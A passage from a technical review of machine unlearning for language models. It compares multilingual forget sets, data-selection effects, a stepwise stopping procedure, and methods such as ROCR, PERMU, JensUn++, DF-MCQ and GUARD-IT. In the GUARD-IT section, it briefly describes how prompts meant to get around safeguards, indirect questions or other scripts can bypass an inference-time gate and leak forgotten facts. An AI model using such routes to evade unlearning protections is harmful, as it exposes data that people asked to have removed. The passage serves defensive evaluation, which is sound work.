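Going from English alone to the best three languages cut full leaks by 36 points and added 10 points of gibberish. Going from three to six cut leaks by another 6 points and added 4 points of gibberish. The later languages therefore added more gibberish for each point of leaks removed, about 0.7 points compared with 0.3 for the earlier ones.

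The paper describes training on all six languages as more damaging to retained facts, and it is more damaging than training on the best three. But training on English alone did just as much damage, so the number of languages doesn't explain it. The gibberish figures are for replies to forget questions, so a model can score low because it still leaks the answers. The row for three languages is flattering because the researchers chose those three after seeing the results for all 20 combinations, with a limit on damage to retained facts.

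### Which additions to choose

The choice of languages mattered about as much as the number. In the set with Hausa and Nepali, the worst three languages left about twice as much residual access as the best three, averaged over five training orders. In the other two sets, they left 1.3 to 1.7 times as much.

Testing each language alone and combining the strongest worked badly. In the set with Japanese and Russian, Japanese was the weakest single language for all three models, yet the best combination of three languages included it for all of them. For Qwen, the three languages that did best individually (English, Spanish and Chinese) were the worst combination of three in the single-order results.

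Forgetting may spread from the strong languages to the same other languages, so that adding Spanish to English gains little. Including Japanese may also lower measured leakage simply by removing it from the test, if forgetting rarely spreads to it from other languages. Counting replies in all six languages avoids this problem. On that measure, combining the three strongest languages gave full leaks in 29.8% of replies for Aya, 25.2% for Qwen and 32.4% for Llama, while three arbitrary combinations averaged 29.4%, 27.3% and 28.5%. Testing each language separately took 18 extra runs per model and brought almost no benefit.

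Skow and colleagues propose a method called COVER that chooses the languages before any unlearning. It uses harmless text in every language and compares the model's internal activations on each example with those on its translation. For a pair of languages, the margin $M_{s \to t}$ is the similarity between an example and its own translation, minus the similarity between that example and the closest unrelated one. The simplest version scores a choice of languages $S$ by the best margin that each left-out language $t$ has with any language in $S$:

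$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

Here $T$ is the set of languages left out. The full version combines this score with related ones, using weights learned from earlier unlearning runs. On new sets of facts, COVER's choices left 7.8% to 27.3% less residual access than an average choice of three. The gains were smaller on real news articles with human translations, at 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when the test started from the beginning of an article. A developer could calculate the same margins between direct and reversed questions about harmless facts, but Skow and colleagues tested the idea only on languages.

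Giving some of the chosen languages more weight in training cut Llama's full leaks from 31.8% to 26.3% and slightly improved its recall of retained facts, from 85.8% to 87.3%. But it also raised the share of gibberish replies from 5.7% to 18.5%. Measuring only leakage and retained facts would have made the change look like an improvement.

### When more forget data does harm

The best-known warning about larger forget sets comes from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ULD. ULD's helper model learns the forget text better from several wordings. To check that this extra data alone didn't explain ULD's results, the researchers gave the same data to older methods on TOFU's 10% forget set. NPO with a retain term got worse at both preserving ability and forgetting. Its utility fell from 0.32 to 0.08, and the p-value for matching the retain-only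 reference model fell from 0.07 to 0.0001.

Rewording may not have caused this. Ji and colleagues added two rewordings of each forget question, but they also tripled the retain set by adding wrong answers to the forget questions. Those wrong answers suit ULD, whose helper model must not learn them. NPO, however, required the model to keep its old predictions on them, even though they were about the authors it was supposed to forget. Tripling the data also tripled the number of training steps in each pass. This result shows that a data set built for one method can ruin another method's results, which is a good reason to change one thing at a time.

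The evidence against adding facts that the model never knew is stronger. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 15 questions about each of 20 invented authors from TOFU. For each author, the model had learned ten of the answers. The deletion request named five of those, plus the five facts that the model had never seen. They ran GA with and without the unknown facts. The table gives the results after 60 steps, when both versions had forgotten the requested facts about equally.

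| Facts tested | Probability of answer, without unknown facts | Probability of answer, with unknown facts | Word overlap, without unknown facts | Word overlap, with unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.424 | 0.402 |
| Known, left out of the request | 0.624 | 0.382 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| Other authors (retain set) | 0.658 | 0.412 | 0.640 | 0.609 |

Before unlearning, the probabilities in all three rows were about 0.995. Including the unknown facts lowered the probability on the retain set by another 0.25 and removed almost nothing extra from the requested facts. Word overlap in written answers fell only from 0.640 to 0.609, so users might not have noticed the damage yet.

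Kim and colleagues explain the harm by splitting the effect of one GA step. For a small step of size $\eta$, the loss on the retain set rises by approximately

$$\eta\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, g_{\text{known}} \cdot g_{\text{retain}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_{\text{unknown}} \cdot g_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

where each $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that group of facts. A large product means that raising the loss on one group also raises it on the other. The product for the unknown facts was much larger throughout training.

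GA's gradients suggest why. The gradient of an answer token's log probability with respect to that token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.005 for a memorised answer with $p = 0.995$ and 0.9, or 180 times as large, for an unknown answer with $p = 0.1$. The unknown facts therefore dominate the early steps, although the model has no knowledge of them to remove. NPO's weighting doesn't prevent this at the start, when every answer has a weight of 1.

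The problem is common when developers have to write the forget set without the original data. Kim and colleagues had a model freely write question-answer pairs about the target authors, and 91% of the pairs covered material that the model being unlearned had never learned. Their own procedure, CONFS, prompts that model for its knowledge of them, follows up on the details, and drops questions it answers inconsistently. This reduced the share to 54%.

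A similar problem could arise with question forms. If the original model can't answer a reversed question about a fact, adding that question makes GA lower the probability of another answer that was already unlikely. Kim and colleagues tested unknown facts, not unfamiliar question forms, but checking each new form on the original model takes little effort.

Removing examples from the forget set can also help. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, found that unlearning did more damage when the forget questions produced widely varying activations. Their method records the model's activations on each question, drops the most unusual 10% of questions, and runs an ordinary unlearning method on the rest. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with topics made up of short factual prompts. The table gives word overlap with the right answers after ten passes of GA, along with TOFU's utility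 score.

| Forget data | Forget set | Nearby facts | Retain set | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.546 | 0.433 |
| All questions | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.381 | 0.182 |
| Random 10% removed | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.411 | 0.211 |
| Unusual 10% removed | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.430 | 0.350 |

Dropping the unusual questions nearly doubled utility without reducing forgetting. The model also lost the facts in the dropped questions, with an overlap of 0.053, probably because of general damage from GA, which also cut the overlap on nearby facts from 0.820 to 0.190. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, known facts missing from the request declined about as fast as facts about unrelated authors. With a gentler method, a developer can't count on the model losing a fact that the forget set leaves out.

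Patil and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from removing the first 10%, and that removing up to half of the set brought no clear further gain. They also measured the trade-off throughout training by plotting utility against forgetting at each pass and taking the area under the curve. For GA, dropping the unusual questions raised this area from 0.343 to 0.387 on the original questions, but only from 0.257 to 0.279 on reworded ones.

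This advice can conflict with widening coverage. Reversed or multiple-choice questions probably produce unusual activations compared with direct questions, so pruning a mixed forget set could remove the forms added to stop leakage. Pruning each form separately would avoid this.

### A stopping procedure

The procedure below is an inference from these experiments, none of which tested it as a whole.

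1. Before training, set a limit on the loss of accuracy for each kind of retain question, on the fall in reply quality and on the share of gibberish replies. Use retain questions that never enter training.
2. Choose two or more question forms for testing only, and keep them the same throughout. If the set of held-out forms shrinks as the forget set grows, the scores stop being comparable.
3. Unlearn with direct questions, and stop when training has closed 95% of the gap on them. Without a retain-only reference model, stop at a fixed leakage rate on the trained forms.
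4. Add one family of forms, such as reversed questions. Start again from the original model and stop at the same point. Replace some existing rows so that the set stays the same size, add retain questions in the same form, and leave out any question that the original model can't answer.
5. Compare the two versions fact by fact on the held-out forms, using at least three training orders.
6. Stop if the gain is within noise or the loss passes a limit, and keep the previous version. Otherwise, add the next family.

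Counting the facts that changed gives a test for noise. Suppose $b$ facts leaked before the addition and no longer do, and $c$ facts have started to leak. If the new form made no difference, each changed fact would be equally likely to have stopped or started leaking, and $b - c$ would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b + c}$. A gain $b - c$ smaller than $2\sqrt{b + c}$ is within noise.

In a hypothetical example, a developer is asked to unlearn 200 facts. The original model answers 52% of 1,000 retain questions correctly, and the developer will accept a drop to 48%.

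| Forget set | Facts leaking in held-out forms | Stopped leaking | Started leaking | Net gain | Noise limit | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 80 | – | – | – | – | 50.5% |
| + reversed questions | 44 | 44 | 8 | 36 | 14.4 | 50.0% |
| + statements | 32 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 9.8 | 49.1% |
| + multiple choice | 28 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8.0 | 48.3% |

Adding reversed questions and adding statements each reduce leakage by more than the noise limit, so the developer keeps both. Adding multiple-choice items stops four more facts from leaking, which could easily be chance, so the developer leaves them out and stops. If adding statements had cut retain accuracy to 47.5%, the developer would have rejected them despite the real gain and kept the version with only reversed questions.

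The test is weak when the set of facts is small. Even if no fact starts to leak, at least five must stop leaking before the gain exceeds the noise limit. With 25 facts, as in one SUITE topic, that is a fall of 20 percentage points, and confirming a smaller fall takes more facts or more topics. The results for GradDiff with retain weights of 1 and 2 differ by only one leaked fact, so confirming that difference would also take more data.

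Adding forms one at a time can also miss a good combination, as happened with Japanese when Skow and colleagues tested languages alone. Four candidate families give only 15 possible combinations, so a developer with a small model can try them all. Testing three training orders for each would take 45 runs.

When a developer repeatedly makes decisions using the same held-out question forms, scores on those forms gradually come to understate leakage. The developer should therefore set aside one more form, test the final version on it once, and report that leakage figure.

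## Unlearning methods that aim at all forms at once

A developer who adds question forms to the forget set one family at a time will always leave some out. Several methods instead act on something that many forms share. For example, five of the six ways of stating or asking for Stephen King's birth year contain his name, so a method that changes how the model processes the name could affect all five without training on any of them. Other methods act on the model's reply, its choice among options or the topic of the user's question. No study has tested any of these methods on every form.

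### Making the model read one name as another

Ye and colleagues call their method ROCR (rank-one concept redirection). It relies on earlier research into how language models recall facts, which found that the activations at the last token of a name gather information about the person in the early layers. Part of each layer turns these activations into a pattern and multiplies the pattern by a matrix $W$ to produce its output. ROCR edits $W$ in one layer so that "Stephen King" leads to the activations that belong to, say, "Donald Trump":

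1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the pattern at the last token of the name. Call this $k_f$.
2. Average the layer's activations at the same token, $h_f$, and do the same for sentences containing "Donald Trump", which gives $h_t$.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_f$ produces its old output plus the difference $h_t - h_f$.

The last step needs no training because it has an exact solution, which simplifies to

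$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(h_t - h_f)\,k_f^{\top}P}{1 + k_f^{\top}P\,k_f}$$

The matrix $P$ removes the part of a pattern that ordinary text uses, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. If a pattern consists only of that part, $P$ turns it into zero and the edit doesn't change its output. The pattern for King moves most of the way to Trump as long as enough of it lies outside that part.

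The table shows the share of the right answer's probability that ROCR removed on ORT, the benchmark that tests knowledge of famous people in four formats. Figures in brackets show the drop on the retain set, where a minus sign means a rise.

| Model | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.5% (3.5%) | 59.6% (7.8%) | 24.5% (3.1%) | 28.7% (1.8%) |
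| Mistral 7B | 59.0% (7.2%) | 44.9% (6.4%) | 18.7% (1.9%) | 22.2% (−3.2%) |

On Llama 3, ROCR removed more of the targeted knowledge than GA, NPO, refusal training and DPO in every format, and it did the least damage to retained questions in nearly every format. But the right multiple-choice option still had a probability of 54% after ROCR, down from 71%. If the questions have four options, correcting for guessing raises the share of knowledge removed to only about 38%, compared with 31% for GA.

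ROCR's forgetting was also about as uneven across formats as GA's. Its score fell 2.4 times as much on fill-in-the-blank items as on multiple-choice items testing the same facts, the same ratio as GA's. The edit therefore deepened forgetting in all four formats but did not have the intended effect of making it less dependent on format.

Redirection also replaces true statements with false ones. After an edit redirected King to Trump, the model answered that King's first published novel was "The Art of the Deal" and that his family settled in Queens when he was 11. Someone who asked a company to delete their data might object more to false answers like these than to the original ones. Ye and colleagues also tried steering the name towards a refusal, which did better than the standard version in some formats but varied more from format to format. Redirecting to random noise worked slightly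 less well.

One ROCR edit takes 21 seconds, while DPO took up to 40 minutes, although the Wikipedia step must also be run once for each model. The researchers edited one person at a time, so their results don't show whether hundreds of edits to the same layer would interfere with one another. ORT also has no reversed questions, such as "Which American horror novelist was born in 1947?" That question doesn't contain King's name, so nothing in it should produce the pattern that ROCR edits.

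### Training the model to answer as if the name were unreadable

PERMU, which Wang and colleagues propose in the same paper as their tests of 13 existing methods, also targets the subject's name. They found that models are about twice as sensitive to small changes in the name as to changes in other words. PERMU adds random noise to the name's tokens as they enter the model, so that the model can't identify the subject. The model's predictions then follow grammar and context, and the true answer ranks much lower among them.

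Training then teaches the model to make similar predictions when the name is intact. If $x$ is the question and $x'$ is the same question with a noisy name, the target is

$$p_{\text{target}} = p(y|x') - C\,p(y|x)$$

where $C$, normally 0.1, pushes the old answer down further. Subtracting probabilities directly can give a negative number. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.9 before the noise and 0.02 after it gets a target of −0.07. The paper also refers to logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and doing the subtraction on those avoids the problem. Ordinary training on the retain set runs alongside.

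The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 7B gave to the right answer. The first three rows use reworded TOFU questions, and the remaining rows use a separate set of short factual questions.

| Test question | Retain-only reference | GA | PERMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded, 1% of authors forgotten | 15.5% | 29.1% | 14.8% |
| Reworded, 5% forgotten | 12.3% | 60.2% | 30.1% |
| Reworded, 10% forgotten | 12.1% | 59.3% | 38.0% |
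| Reversed | 17.0% | 69.9% | 56.5% |
| Alias in place of the name | 17.0% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| One step further, such as the birthday of Prince Charles's son | 19.1% | 91.1% | 70.3% |

PERMU matched the reference on reworded questions when the forget set was small, but at 10% the right answer was three times as likely as it should have been. PERMU barely helped with aliases, probably because the model learns to misread particular tokens and an alias consists of different ones. Instructing the model to act as if it had never known the subject did much better on aliases, with a probability of 48.8%, but lowered utility.

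Raising $C$ removes more knowledge but lowers utility. On Phi, a smaller model, with 1% of TOFU forgotten, raising $C$ from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the probability on reworded questions from 22.8% to 12.2% and utility from 50.1 to 47.7. At 0.3, the probability fell to 2.7% and utility to 39.7. Some of the leakage in the table may therefore come from a low $C$. The researchers tried the higher values only on rewordings, so it isn't clear whether raising $C$ would also help with aliases and reversed questions.

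### Refusing at any point in the answer

After unlearning, a model can stop giving an answer in full but still complete it when given the beginning. JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed alongside the SUITE dataset, directly trains the model not to complete such answers.

They first chose a refusal that was natural for the model. They asked it questions it couldn't answer, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on 12 May 1863, and added one word to the front of its typical reply. For Llama, the resulting refusal was "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

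In half of the training examples, the refusal follows the question immediately. In the rest, it follows the first few tokens of the true answer, and shorter openings are more common. For example, if the answer is "73 seconds", the model may be given "73" and trained to continue with "Unfortunately". The training target at every position within the opening is also "Unfortunately", so each partial answer trains the model to switch to the refusal at several points.

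The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Unlike the GA loss, it is bounded above and below, so training can't keep lowering it indefinitely. It compares the model's predictions with the refusal on the forget set, and with the original model's predictions on the retain set. The first token of each reply gets half the weight, since a wrong start affects everything after it.

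The two parts pull with very different force. Early in training the model still matches its original on the retain set, so almost all the pressure comes from forgetting. Later the forget loss fades and the retain loss takes over. JensUn++ evens this out by rescaling the forget loss as training goes on:

$$L = \lambda_f\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\| + \epsilon}\,L_f + \lambda_r L_r$$

Here $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the forget and retain losses, $g_f$ and $g_r$ are their gradients with respect to the model's output scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. With the chosen weights, $\lambda_f = 0.33$ and $\lambda_r = 1$, the gradient from forgetting stays about a third the size of the gradient from retaining. The rescaling applies only while both losses are above a very small threshold.

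Some retain examples also begin with a forget question and its refusal, to train the model to answer normally after it has refused. This is useful because Pan and Wang's RMU model stopped answering questions on other subjects after a few biology questions.

When Llama 3.2 3B unlearned the four SUITE topics one after another, JensUn++ had a worst-case leakage of 3%, compared with 14% to 38% for the other methods. The table shows how much each method damaged the knowledge the model was meant to keep. The last column covers the facts closest to the target, such as the Challenger's earlier flights.

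| Method | Retain accuracy | Accuracy on the closest facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| GradDiff | 47.4% | 17.3% |
| NPO | 43.3% | 24.0% |
| PDU | 51.8% | 30.7% |
| JensUn | 50.0% | 25.3% |
| JensUn++ | 51.6% | 38.7% |

The three facts that JensUn++ leaked were all about Britney Spears's conservatorship, the last topic. Leakage on the other three topics was zero at the end, so later training hadn't brought the earlier facts back. Accuracy fell most on the closest facts, but the percentages fit a test of 75 questions, in which case the drop was only four questions. On Ministral 3B, worst-case leakage was also 3%, but accuracy on the closest facts fell further, from 38.7% to 29.3%.

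These results depend partly on SUITE's broad training data. With the narrow set of direct questions, JensUn++ also leaked very little, but it erased the model's other knowledge of the shuttle. The method seems to spread forgetting widely, so the retain set has to limit what is forgotten.

SUITE's forget questions include no multiple-choice items. A reply such as "A" isn't the opening of any true answer, so training on partial answers doesn't directly teach the model to withhold it. Ordinary refusal training had very little effect on multiple-choice items in ORT, so a developer who plans to use JensUn++ should test that form first.

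### Flattening the choice among options

One method trains on the form that others handle worst. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that many unlearning methods only hide a fact behind wrong answers, so the model can still pick out the right one when it sees it. A model that had really forgotten would be unsure which answer was right. Their method, DF-MCQ, trains for that uncertainty:

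1. Ask the model to write 20 passages about the person.
2. Have it turn each passage into multiple-choice questions, which gives 300 to 400 per person. Nobody has to mark the right options.
3. Train the model to give every option letter the same probability. On questions about 100 other celebrities, train it to keep its original choices.

The loss on the forget questions is the KL divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the model's probabilities for the answer options and a uniform distribution. With five options, this equals $\log 5$ minus the entropy of the model's probabilities, so it is zero only when the model gives every option the same probability.

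Sun and colleagues tested DF-MCQ on Llama 3.1 8B with ten people who have Wikipedia pages, two at a time. They compared it with a method that teaches the model false facts about each person.

| Test | Original | False facts | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, word overlap with the answer | 53.0% | 21.0% | 10.7% |
| Open questions, share refused | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
| Five-option multiple choice, accuracy | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
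| Yes-or-no, "yes" to the true answer | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Yes-or-no, "yes" to false answers | 30–48% | 100% | 58–66% |

Training only on option letters also made the model refuse open questions, whereas with most methods, forgetting trained on written answers doesn't carry over to choosing option letters. The open questions weren't a fully independent test, though, because the researchers had adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write a passage about the person.

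The model also refused the yes-or-no questions until the prompt required a yes or no. It then said "yes" more often for true answers than for false ones, which could be a trace of the old knowledge. But only 23 questions had true answers, and with another set of false answers the model said "yes" 69% to 75% of the time. Most of the 77.6% is therefore probably a habit of saying "yes" to any question about the person.

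DF-MCQ damaged knowledge of related subjects mostly in the format it trained on, multiple-choice questions. Performance on open questions about these subjects, such as the town where one of the people was born, was unaffected, but accuracy on the multiple-choice versions fell from 76.7% to 63.2%. After correction for guessing, that is a loss of about a quarter of what the model knew.

The model replied that it couldn't find any information about a person with that name when asked about the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. This reply suits a request to forget someone entirely, but not a request to forget only Steve Jobs's medical history.

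### Steering the model only when a question matches

ROCR, PERMU, JensUn++ and DF-MCQ all change the model's weights. GUARD-IT, introduced in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model is answering. It has a preparation stage and a live stage.

In preparation, GUARD-IT uses a small separate model to convert each forget document into a vector that reflects its meaning, then groups similar documents into clusters. For each cluster, it stores the centre and the average activations that the documents produce about a quarter of the way through the main model's layers.

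When a user asks something, the small model converts the question into a vector too. If this is close enough to a cluster's centre, a gate opens and GUARD-IT changes the main model's activations $h$ to

$$h' = (h - \alpha\hat{v})\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha\hat{v}\|}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the cluster's stored direction without the part it shares with retained text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The fraction restores the activations to their original length, which helps to keep the replies fluent. If no cluster is close enough, the question goes through the unmodified model.

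The gate handled rewording well. A small Llama model scored the same on the original and reworded questions from TOFU's smallest forget set at every strength. On WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, GUARD-IT cut accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to chance, while the MMLU score fell by less than a point.

The weak point is that the gate can miss questions. On TOFU's 5% forget set, it opened for 86% of plain forget questions and 1% of unrelated ones, so about one forget question in seven reached a model with its knowledge intact. When Turani and colleagues wrapped the questions in prompts designed to get around safeguards, the gate opened for only 74%.

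A worst-case rule counts a fact as missed if any rewording gets past the gate. If each of 15 rewordings had an independent 14% chance of getting past, about 90% of the facts ($1 - 0.86^{15}$) would be missed. Rewordings of a question have similar vectors, so the true figure is probably much closer to 14%. The published tests don't measure it.

A gate that only counted matching words worked as well as the one based on meaning. This suggests that the test questions shared many words with the forget documents. An indirect question that avoids the name, or a question in another script, would share far fewer.

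The model may also still answer when the gate opens. When asked about one invented author's parents, the 8-billion-parameter Llama correctly said that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer, though the two smaller models got it wrong.

GUARD-IT leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has them, or who can switch off the stored vectors, can recover the original model. The vectors also come from the forget data, so they need protection too. But a developer can add an unlearning request in minutes, and inspect or undo it later. Performance also held steady over ten requests in a row, while most of the weight-changing methods in the same test broke down. GUARD-IT could suit a company that serves a model through its own website, but not one that publishes the weights.

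### What each method needs and what remains untested

| Method | What the developer needs | Weakest tested form | Forms not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCR | The name, a replacement name and a sample of ordinary text | Multiple choice | Reversed questions, other languages |
| PERMU | Questions with the name marked, and a retain set | Aliases | Multiple choice, blanks, other languages |
| JensUn++ | Forget and retain sets that mark the boundary closely | Indirect questions | Multiple choice, other scripts |
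| DF-MCQ | Several hundred generated multiple-choice items per person | Yes-or-no questions | Reversed questions, blanks, other languages |
| GUARD-IT | The forget text, and control over how users reach the model | Questions that the gate misses | Reversed and indirect questions, other languages |

The published scores can't be used to rank these methods, because the studies used different facts, models and measures. PERMU and GUARD-IT were compared with a retain-only reference model, while ROCR, JensUn++ and DF-MCQ were not. JensUn++ has the strongest evidence on reworded, reversed and indirect questions, since its 3% figure includes every fact that leaked in response to at least one of dozens of prompts.

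The methods in the table partly fill each other's gaps. DF-MCQ did well on multiple choice, which SUITE leaves out, and JensUn++ did well on the reversed and fill-in-the-blank questions that DF-MCQ's tests leave out. A developer could add flattened multiple-choice items to the JensUn++ forget set, with matching items in the retain set to limit the damage to the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. None of these studies tried this combination.
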